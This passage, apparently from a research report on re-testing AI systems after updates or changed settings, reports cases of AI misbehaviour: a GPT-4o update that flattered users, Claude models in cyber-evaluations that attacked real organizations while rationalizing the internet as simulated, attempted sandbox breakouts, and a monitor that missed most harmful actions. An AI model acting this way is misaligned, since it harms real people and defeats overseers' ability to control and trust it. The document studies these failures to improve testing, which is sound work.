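A standing test would need questions written within hours of an event, and testers would have to put them to chatbots immediately. Asking again a day and a week later would show whether an early mistake persisted. The cost is manageable, since Zhang and colleagues produced more than 1,100 questions for about $700. Speed is harder to achieve because a person still has to check the questions. In the Zhang project, the human checker rejected about 15% of those that had passed every automatic check.

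The questions should mix surprising events that happened with plausible ones that didn't, so that a chatbot can't do well by confirming or denying every event. Some should omit the date, and some should depend on the event without mentioning it, like the request for a foreword. Testers should use the free versions that most people have, repeat each question several times, and record whether the chatbot searched so that they can tell which step failed.

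Chatbots also need a rule for facts that are still in dispute. On 3 January, the White House confirmed the operation in Venezuela, but EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* showed that many pictures of Maduro in custody were fake. A chatbot could have correctly reported the capture while presenting fake pictures of it as real.

Testers could keep a dated answer key that marks each claim as confirmed, disputed or false at the time of the test. For a disputed claim, the right answer would report who says what and say that the claim is unconfirmed. A flat yes or no would count as a mistake, even if later reporting proved it right. Grading only against the final facts would reward lucky guesses and penalize justified caution.

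The scoring should also consider where in an answer a warning appears. When NPR asked about a story that a French magazine had supposedly published, Meta AI's answer presented the report as real and included a note of doubt only in the sixth paragraph. A guide from the BBC/EBU project lists an over-confident tone and refusals to answer legitimate news questions as separate problems, and a standing test could also score them separately.

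Testers can't measure a chatbot's error rate precisely from a single event. To measure a rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, they would need nearly 400 independent questions. Questions about the same event aren't independent, because a chatbot that fails to search when answering one will probably fail on the others, so testers would have to combine results from many events.

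## Safety tests of language models after an update or a change of setting

A model's score on a news test can depend heavily on the search software around it, and safety results can also depend on the test conditions. A test for harmful behaviour covers one version of a language model, with particular instructions, filters and tools, in a particular setting, such as a conversation with a stranger or a sealed-off computer network. If any of these changes, the old result may no longer hold. Somebody has to test again to find out, whether or not the law requires it, unless there is a formal guarantee that the change doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

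An update can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless, as happened in 2023 research cited in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Some AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, also change without a new release, because they save notes, write tools or adjust their own weights as they work. An early safety test doesn't cover what they store later. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, experience from harmless tasks can make such an agent less safe.

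### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

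OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how an April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train a chat model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, such as accuracy, safety and how much users like the answer. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

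For example, suppose a candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on the signals that favour agreeable answers, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Two separate changes each move a tenth of the total weight away from the main signal.

| Weight on the main signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, before the update | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 70%, after either change alone | 7.1 | 6.9 |
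| 60%, after both changes | 6.8 | 7.2 |

After either change alone, training still favours the candid answer. After both, it favours flattery.

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat quality. The small group of users who tried it in a live comparison also liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered deliberate misuse, and OpenAI also checked the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it.

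Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers and released the update, a decision it now calls wrong. The live comparison was a particularly weak check for this fault because OpenAI judges such comparisons partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new training signal rewarded. A model that had learned to please users would do well in both training and the comparison.

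OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Its account gives no sycophancy scores for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the update was or how good its replacement was.

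### A filter trained on the previous model

A model update can also disable a safety filter that nobody has changed. Some filters classify a message by its embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that the language model computes from the text. After an update, the same message produces different numbers, but the filter still applies the rule it learned from the old ones.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this problem. They took 10,000 reader comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and computed embeddings with two small Qwen models. They trained a simple classifier on 7,000 of the comments, and on 2,000 others its AUC was 85 to 90. They then left the classifier alone and disturbed the test embeddings:

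z′ = (z + ε) / ‖z + ε‖

Here z is the original embedding, which has length 1, and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Dividing by the new length brings the result back to length 1.

When the noise level σ was below 0.01, the AUC fell by less than 5%. Above 0.02, the classifier did little better than chance, and at 0.028 its AUC was 49.75. Adding more noise made little difference.

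Most of the damage didn't show in the filter's confidence scores. Average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of the wrong answers had confidence above 80%. Among answers with 90% confidence, only 56% were right. Confidence depends on how far an embedding lies from the boundary between toxic and harmless. Noise pushes many embeddings across that boundary but doesn't, on the whole, move them closer to it. An operator who watched only average confidence would see a moderate drop and couldn't tell that the filter was now guessing.

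Sahoo and colleagues describe the collapse as the effect of a 1% to 2% drift, equivalent to a turn of about one degree. Their formula implies a much larger one. The noise applies separately to each of 896 numbers, so with σ at 0.02 it moves the embedding by about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

or 60% of its length, which turns it by about 31 degrees. Even σ = 0.01, which the classifier survived, moves the embedding by 30%. The filter was much sturdier than the percentages suggest.

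Another result is hard to explain. Sahoo and colleagues report that the AUC also fell to around 50 at the largest drift when they added one fixed vector to every embedding. Before rescaling, the vector adds the same amount to every comment's score, so the ranking of the comments, which is all that AUC depends on, stays the same. The rescaling should change little, so somebody should repeat the experiment before relying on its thresholds.

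They also found that toxic and harmless comments were harder to separate in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, and attributed this to the tuning. But the tuned model was almost seven times as large, so size might explain the difference.

None of this involved a real update. According to the paper's appendix, real updates may move embeddings in other ways, and the size of the drift in commercial updates is unknown. Light retraining might barely move embeddings. A replacement model trained from scratch could use the same positions in an embedding for different features, which would make the old filter useless.

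The paper's practical advice to retrain the filter for every version of the model and check it on labelled examples is still sound. This should take little work, because the labels marking comments as toxic stay correct when the model changes, so the developer only has to run the same comments through the new model.

### When a simulated internet was real

In 2026, some safety tests ran in a different setting than the testers believed. Before releasing a Claude model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that a misconfiguration had left some of these exercises connected to the internet, although the instructions had told Claude that it was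 in a simulation with no internet access. In six runs, Claude models entered the systems of three real organizations. In August, Anthropic found another incident, which had occurred in January.

The exercises relied on the assumption that the network was sealed and the model could reach only fictional targets. Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models themselves could do, which was safe only if the network was sealed. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look. When the assumption failed, the result was a concept shift, because an attack that was the correct response to the task when the company was fictional was a serious wrong when the company was real.

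In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model), mainly because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed the models for biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and for recklessness, meaning they were willing to do harm to finish a task.

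The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, whose behaviour worried Anthropic most. The model could recognize signs of the real internet, but it rarely did so during the task. In its reasoning in the original run, it treated responses from outside systems as such signs only about 1% of the time. When researchers showed the same responses one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be probably real.

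The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model stopped following its original route only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

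The other two models that Anthropic examined closely behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, but it continued in most replays, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide its actions. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the transcripts and staff, but METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

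### What the earlier tests had missed

Anthropic's audits before release had shown no sign of behaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and could not be solved within the permitted area. Anthropic has since added one.

One of its monitoring systems had a related weakness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

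Anthropic also had a faint warning during training. It made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained without tasks that teach a model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only giving up. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released it because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

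OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o. At both companies, people preferred the version with weaker evidence of good behaviour, and the evidence against it was too vague to outweigh their preference.

Anthropic later built simulated versions of the incidents and ran them on eight models. In the first test, it counted runs with at least one severely harmful action in a hacking exercise. In the second, it counted attempts to break out of a restricted environment during ordinary coding work.

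| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models here, did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But on the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so a good result on one test of recklessness doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

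### A similar incident at a government institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026, this time in a test where internet access was deliberately allowed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

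The two incidents suggest very different rates. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure was nine out of 43, or about one in five. Anthropic's figure covers many models and exercises, and most of those runs probably never reached the internet. A developer who took either number as the general rate of such behaviour could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

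AISI's researchers then studied the behaviour in simulated versions of their own exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. Asking a model what it would consider harmful is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does.

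### Right skill, wrong goal

An older experiment with a video game shows more simply how a system can perform well in training and then competently do the wrong thing. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only way to score. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The program still ran skilfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

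Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. In one game, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" always earned the same points in the training levels, so adding more levels of that kind could not have distinguished the two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training in an ambiguous environment may lead to goal misgeneralization.

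Sometimes even a human observer cannot tell from the training what the goal is. The same researchers trained a program to find a yellow line in a maze, which left open whether the colour or the shape mattered. When they then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

Anthropic suggests a partly similar explanation for Mythos 5. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one when the evidence is unclear. That assumption was usually correct during training, as was the assumption that the coin is on the right. The comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic found no single cause and biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on.

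GPT-4o's flattery is simpler to explain, because the reward had come to favour agreeable answers and the model learned to give them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human feedback may similarly reward agents for work that only looks correct, and that over a long task even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many actions before anyone notices.

Recent language models stick to an assigned goal better than their predecessors, but the improvement depends on the circumstances. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most current models kept to their goal in a simulated stock-trading task, even under deliberate pressure to abandon it. When researchers had them continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed, they often strayed too, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted.

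Anthropic saw a similar effect when it inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into a run of Mythos 5. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A test that starts every model with a clean record would miss both effects.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

These cases aren't enough to conclude that alignment tests can't predict behaviour in a new setting, because all of them became known when something went wrong. Updates that change nothing don't lead to incident reports. A model with broad enough training might also keep behaving well in settings that its developers never tested.

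Experiments with CoinRun support this reply. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the program went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication by other researchers, found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the program to find them wherever they were.

Claude's results are similar. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more of the tasks that teach limits. This version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning in new scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher is worse, while the released model averaged 4.1. The two newest models averaged about 1.7, although Anthropic had not closely tracked biased reasoning while training them. Training for other purposes had apparently reduced it too.

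Variety in training helps only if it separates the intended goal from whatever usually accompanies it. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout and difficulty, but this didn't help until the coin's position varied too. In another game, the reward was a piece of cheese near one corner of a maze, and the program kept heading for the corner until the area in which the cheese could appear was quite large. Game designers can see which association training needs to break, but Anthropic learned only after its models had entered real systems that they needed practice at telling real systems from simulated ones.

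Tests need the same kind of variety, and separate scores for the unusual cases. If only 2% of the levels in a CoinRun test had the coin in a different place, a program that always ran to the right would still pass at least 98% of them.

Researchers also have to work out whether a better score reflects better behaviour or better recognition of tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the newer models' improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, considered that it might be in a test. It did so more often in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI system.

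A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it expects no real victims. The second happened in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 said the setting was simulated in every severely harmful run. They were correct, which makes the behaviour easier to excuse, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting it as important evidence anyway. That seems right, given that Mythos 5 had already said the real internet was simulated.

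More realistic tests would reduce the uncertainty. AISI has built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. In this simulation, models consider the possibility of a test much less often than they do in the tool AISI based it on. AISI also compared the simulated tasks with records of its staff's use of Claude.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues for relying less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorization. The GPT-4o update supports this up to a point, since ordinary use exposed the model's flattery within days, after every release test had missed it. But that flattery was visible to millions of users, while the two affected organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found the intrusions about three months after the earliest one, and only because an incident at OpenAI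 had prompted it to search its own records.

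## Methods for testing a model again after a shift

Anthropic found the intrusions by searching records it already had, which takes far less work than designing a new test. Other operators can also start by checking data they already collect, and pay people for new labels only where those checks fall short. These checks work only if some of the old evidence still holds, and after a sudden shift the operator may not know which part does.

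### Monitoring the inputs

A drift detector compares a recent batch of inputs, called a window, with a reference batch from the time of the original test. It measures how different the two batches are and raises an alarm if a difference that large would rarely occur between batches from the same source. Operators often define "rarely" as less than 5% of the time, so about one window in 20 sets off an alarm even when nothing has changed.

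Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients normally have a fever. In a window of 200 patients, the standard error of that share is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 2.8 points, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate goes off once the share passes about 24.7%. With 2,000 patients, this threshold drops to about 21.5%. The larger window can detect smaller changes but takes ten times as long to fill.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares shift detectors on satellite and aerial images. Larger windows generally improved detection, though how much depended on the detector, the model and the shift. A detector that uses the Cramér–von Mises test did well even with the smallest windows, so waiting for more data isn't always necessary.

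An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not that the model has become worse. For example, fevers can become more common without affecting a model's accuracy. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) measures how often this distinction matters for mobile network models. It counts a window as harmful if the model's error was at least 1.5 times its reference level, and as harmless if it was at most 1.2 times.

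| What the detector watches | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in harmless windows | Alarms in harmless windows, averaging over five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 38% | 31% | 53% |
| The model's internal activity | 58% | 34% | 60% |
| An estimate of the model's error | 82% | 9% | 8% |

The input detector raised an alarm almost as often when nothing was wrong as when something was. It flagged 43% of windows in one harmless condition, but only 13% in one where the model had become much worse. Averaging over more data increased its false alarms, because with enough data it picks up differences too small to matter. The error estimate worked far better, but most hospitals and banks have nothing comparable because they learn the correct answers late.

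Some harmful changes don't show up in the inputs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of criminals who change their methods but keep the overall pattern of transactions the same. A detector that watches only inputs would miss this. When an alarm does go off, the operator still has to find the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that input drift alone doesn't identify the source of a change, so a broken data feed and a new group of customers could set off the same alarm.

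*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes watching for disagreement between models. If models that agree on the old data start to disagree on new inputs, at least one of them is getting those inputs wrong. A harmless change that leaves them in agreement should not set off an alarm. The paper proves that its method detects deterioration, but only under certain assumptions about how the data change. If the right answers changed while the inputs stayed the same, the models would still agree, and the method would miss the deterioration.

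An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, recommends writing down in advance which assumption each monitor checks, what level triggers a response, how quickly the response must come and who has the authority to order it.

### Reweighting the old test

If a shift has changed only the share of cases in each class, testers can still use their old test set. Write p for the old distribution and q for the new one. Since q(x | y) then equals p(x | y), the ratio of new to old probability for any case is

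q(x, y) / p(x, y) = [q(y) · p(x | y)] / [p(y) · p(x | y)] = q(y) / p(y)

This ratio is the weight, w(y). Testers multiply each old case by the weight of its class, which gives an estimate of the error rate on new data:

(1/n) · Σ w(yᵢ) · eᵢ

where n is the number of old test cases and eᵢ is 1 if the model got case i wrong and 0 otherwise.

The earlier hospital alarm missed 10 of 50 infected patients and went off wrongly for 95 of the 950 others. When prevalence rises from 5% to 20%, each infected patient gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and each uninfected patient gets 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84. The 10 missed infections now count as 40 and the 95 false alarms as 80, so the estimated accuracy is 88%. The hospital would expect the same accuracy from testing 1,000 new patients, but this estimate requires no new labels.

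The estimate of 40 missed infections is less precise than a new test would be, because it is based on only 50 real infected patients. Its 95% interval runs from about 18 to 62.

The hospital also needs to know the new prevalence, q. If sensitivity is still 80% and specificity still 90%, it can work this out from the share of patients who set off the alarm, a:

a = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), so q = (a − 0.1) / 0.7

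An alarm rate of 24% gives a prevalence of 20%, which is correct.

Now suppose specificity has also fallen to 75%. The alarm rate is 36%, and the formula gives a prevalence of 37% instead of the true 20%. Using weights from that estimate, the hospital would calculate an accuracy of 86% when the true figure is 76%, and nothing in the arithmetic would look wrong.

For covariate shift, the weight is q(x) / p(x), so old cases that resemble the new inputs count more. This fails if the old data contain no such cases, which is why NIST had to draw masks on its photographs. Reweighting also can't correct for concept shift. If only the right answers change, q(x) equals p(x), so every weight is 1 and the reweighted score equals the old score. In the textbook example where everyone swaps the words "cat" and "dog", a classifier that used to be 95% accurate would still score 95% on the reweighted test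 but be right only 5% of the time in use.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested repairs for both kinds of shift on programs that sort requests by what the user wants. Each program decides only when its confidence passes a threshold, which the researchers set to reach a precision of at least 90%, meaning that at least 90% of its decisions are right. Coverage is the share of requests on which the program decides. To create label shift, the researchers raised the share of requests outside the program's scope to 30%. To create concept shift, they turned some confident, correct decisions into errors.

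| Shift | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | None | 75.3% | – |
| Label shift | Reweighting with the exact new shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Label shift | Reweighting with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept shift, severity 5% | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Concept shift, severity 10% | New labels | No decisions | 0% |

Reweighting with the exact shares restored the precision, but the program then left more than half of the requests to someone else. An operator would normally have only estimated shares, and with those the program missed its target. After the larger concept shift, the program could not find a threshold that met the standard even with new labels, so it stopped deciding altogether. This is safe, but the operator would then need a better model.

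Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that collected labels for 5% of the traffic. After a concept shift of 2.5%, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If a probe is one request, the monitor had about 100 labels after 2,000 probes. The shift would add two or three errors to those labels, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Comparing the old version with the new one

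Developers who have adapted a model can run the old and new versions on the same requests. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for evaluating language models in use, suggest measuring how often the outcome changes:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

For a request x, gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorizing an action. D is the probability that the next version produces a different type of outcome for the same request.

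D, the share of requests on which the two versions disagree, requires no labeling and can reveal changes that don't appear in the totals. Suppose both versions refuse 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests. If D is 6%, the new version answers 30 requests that the old one refused and refuses 30 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is the same, but somebody should read the 30 new answers.

A low D is much weaker evidence. Abbas and colleagues note that it doesn't count changes in the content of an answer if the outcome type stays the same, so a chatbot that starts recommending a dangerous dose would count as unchanged. D is also zero when both versions make the same outdated mistake, which is likely soon after a shift. And if only one user in 100 speaks a certain language, the new version could treat all of them differently from the old one and D would still be 1%. Abbas and colleagues recommend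 running each update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh set from the shifted data, and scoring separately whether the answers are right. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments with the statistic.

D can also be high because of randomness. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on tasks that require clicking the right spot in a screenshot. Success or failure differed on up to 17.4% of tasks between two models, and on up to 10.4% between repeated runs of a single model. The set-ups weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, testers should run the old version twice before attributing every difference to an update.

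Equal scores on an old test don't prove that two versions perform equally well. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes accepting an update only if a lower confidence bound on the change in score stays above a loss that the developers agreed to tolerate. For scores between 0 and 1 on n cases, with an accepted error probability e, the bound before any correction for a biased grader is

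observed change − √( 2 ln(1/e) / n )

With 10,000 cases and e at 5%, the subtracted term is 2.4 points. If the two versions tie, the developers can rule out a loss of more than 2.4 points, but not a smaller one. The paper also compares every update with a fixed reference version. Without this comparison, ten updates could each lose one point, pass each time, and leave the model ten points worse.

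Developers don't have to redo every part of an evaluation after each update. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends reusing task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a workflow, but collecting new evidence about the model's outputs if the model has changed materially. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* accepts targeted tests after minor changes, but suggests that a robot's whole system may need to be evaluated again if its physical authority or core behaviour changes.

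### Replaying old evidence through a new model

Zhang and colleagues also tested a way to re-certify visual skills with fewer requests. Visual skills are small programs that choose which parts of a screenshot a model should zoom in on before it clicks. A skill that helps one model can hurt another, so each skill needs another check when the model changes. Running a skill in full takes two to four requests per task. A replay takes only one, because the new model just reads the zoomed views that the old model had chosen.

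The researchers tried this for two changes, from Claude Haiku to Sonnet and from Sonnet to Opus, on two collections of desktop tasks. The main weakness was that replays reused the old model's zoomed views, none of which contained the target in 4% to 18% of tasks. On those tasks, the new model clicked correctly in at most 9% of replays, compared with 21% to 45% when it chose its own views. A replay can therefore underrate a new model that would have zoomed in on a better place.

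Even so, replay alone led to decisions at least as good as those from every method that added a limited number of full runs per skill. This is weaker evidence for replay than it sounds, because no skill detectably changed from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, when the model changed. Skills raised accuracy by 10 to 18 points on one collection and lowered it or made no difference on the other, whichever model used them. Keeping the old decisions was best in three of four settings. In the fourth, replay underestimated the skills' benefit, which happened to produce the right decision for some harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison can't test the situation that makes re-certification necessary.

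Full retesting also wrongly kept two skills after the change from Haiku to Sonnet. They had looked neutral or slightly helpful on 96 tasks from 12 applications, but they lowered accuracy by about 6 and 10 points on other applications. Repeating the same tasks would not have helped, because they came from too few applications. Replay saved a moderate number of requests, using 192 per skill instead of 356.

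These tests measured skill at clicking, but developers could reuse safety evidence in the same way by giving a new model the transcripts of an older one. That could show whether the new model continues a bad plan, as many models did in the stock-trading experiment, but not what it would do wrong on its own.

### Certified update regions

Developers can sometimes restrict an update in advance so that the model keeps a property it was tested for. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start with a model that meets a requirement, such as 80% accuracy on an existing task. They compute a region around the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) where every setting also meets the requirement. If later training moves the parameters outside this region, the method moves them back inside.

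In the simplest version, each parameter has its own interval. If one parameter's interval runs from 0.8 to 1.3 and retraining pushes the parameter to 1.6, the method sets it to 1.3. The guarantee holds regardless of the new data or the training method. To protect several old tasks at once, developers keep the parameters where the tasks' regions overlap.

Nobody can test every setting in a region, so the method calculates upper and lower limits for the output of each layer of the network and uses them to calculate the limits for the next. The true output always falls within these limits, but they are wider than necessary because they combine worst cases that may never occur together. The excess grows with the size of the network, and the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change.

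The guarantee also needs a measure with fixed limits, such as accuracy, and independent test cases from the original distribution. Because those cases are only a sample, developers have to add a margin. For a measure between 0 and 1, it is

√( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

where N is the number of cases and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 cases and β at 5%, the margin is 3.9 points. To guarantee 80% accuracy, every setting in the region would have to score at least 83.9% on the sample.

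Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on hate-speech filters built on five language models. They kept each language model fixed and certified only one simple layer on top of it. After retraining on five other collections of posts, the filters often kept a substantial guaranteed accuracy on the original collection, though their results on the new one were sometimes slightly worse. This could be useful to a company that updates its filter often, but the guarantee covers far less than a whole language model and would no longer apply if the supplier replaced that model.

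A more basic limitation after a sudden shift is that the guarantee covers only the old data, so it can show that a filter still recognizes old insults but not that it recognizes new ones. After a concept shift, the guarantee may even hinder retraining, because a filter that must stay accurate on old labels is less able to learn that "Android" has become an insult.

### Fresh labels and the rule of three

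To find out how often a model is right when the answers may have changed, somebody has to label new cases. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how many. If a system fails at rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can look for the value of p at which such a clean result would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

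n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a model has no failures in n independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. No failures in 300 cases therefore supports a failure rate below about 1%. The exact minimum for 1% is 299 cases.

Good systems can easily fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. One failure in 300 raises the upper confidence bound to about 1.6%, and a test that allows one failure needs 473 cases to support the 1% claim. Testers have to choose between the two plans beforehand, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding cases until the system passes.

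The number of labels rises quickly when the claim has to hold for each group:

| Claim: failure rate below 1% | Labels needed | Time at 100 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| For all users together | 300 | 3 days |
| For each of eight groups | 2,400 | 24 days |
| For each of eight groups, with 95% confidence in all eight results together | 4,040 | 41 days |
| For a group that makes up 2% of cases, using a random sample | 15,000 | 150 days |

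Testing can therefore take longer than retraining. Researchers needed only five days of training to adapt the language model to pandemic tweets, and Instacart updated its predictions every hour. Testers can avoid the 150-day wait in the last row by choosing cases by group, but only if they know who belongs to which group.

Certifying a model takes many more test cases when it barely meets its requirement. Priye and colleagues consider 50 groups and an error limit of 10%. If the true error rate is 5%, each group needs 450 cases for an 80% chance of passing. If it is 9%, each group needs 13,407 cases, and improving the model may take fewer resources than testing it.

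Developers can get more use out of a small number of labels by combining them with predictions for many unlabelled cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a monitor designed to raise an alarm only when performance has worsened by more than a tolerated amount, with a limit on the rate of false alarms.

Automatic graders also reduce the number of labels needed, but they can be biased. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* simulated a grader that overrated new versions by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A process that used this grader's scores without checking them accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. A process that first checked the grader against a more reliable one accepted no harmful updates, but it also rejected about a third of the good updates when it used 5,000 cases for the test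 and 5,000 for the check.

New tests can contain mistakes. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in software that changes while they work, such as a clinic's booking site where the location of a session moves. Before running an agent, the researchers check that the change happens at the right moment, that the task is still solvable and that the grader can tell right results from wrong ones, because otherwise people might blame the agent for a broken test. The results depended heavily on what the screen showed. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 bookings without extra information, in two with a reminder to check the original page, and in 15 when the site displayed the new location before confirmation. A test with a more helpful screen than the real site would make the agent look much safer than it is.

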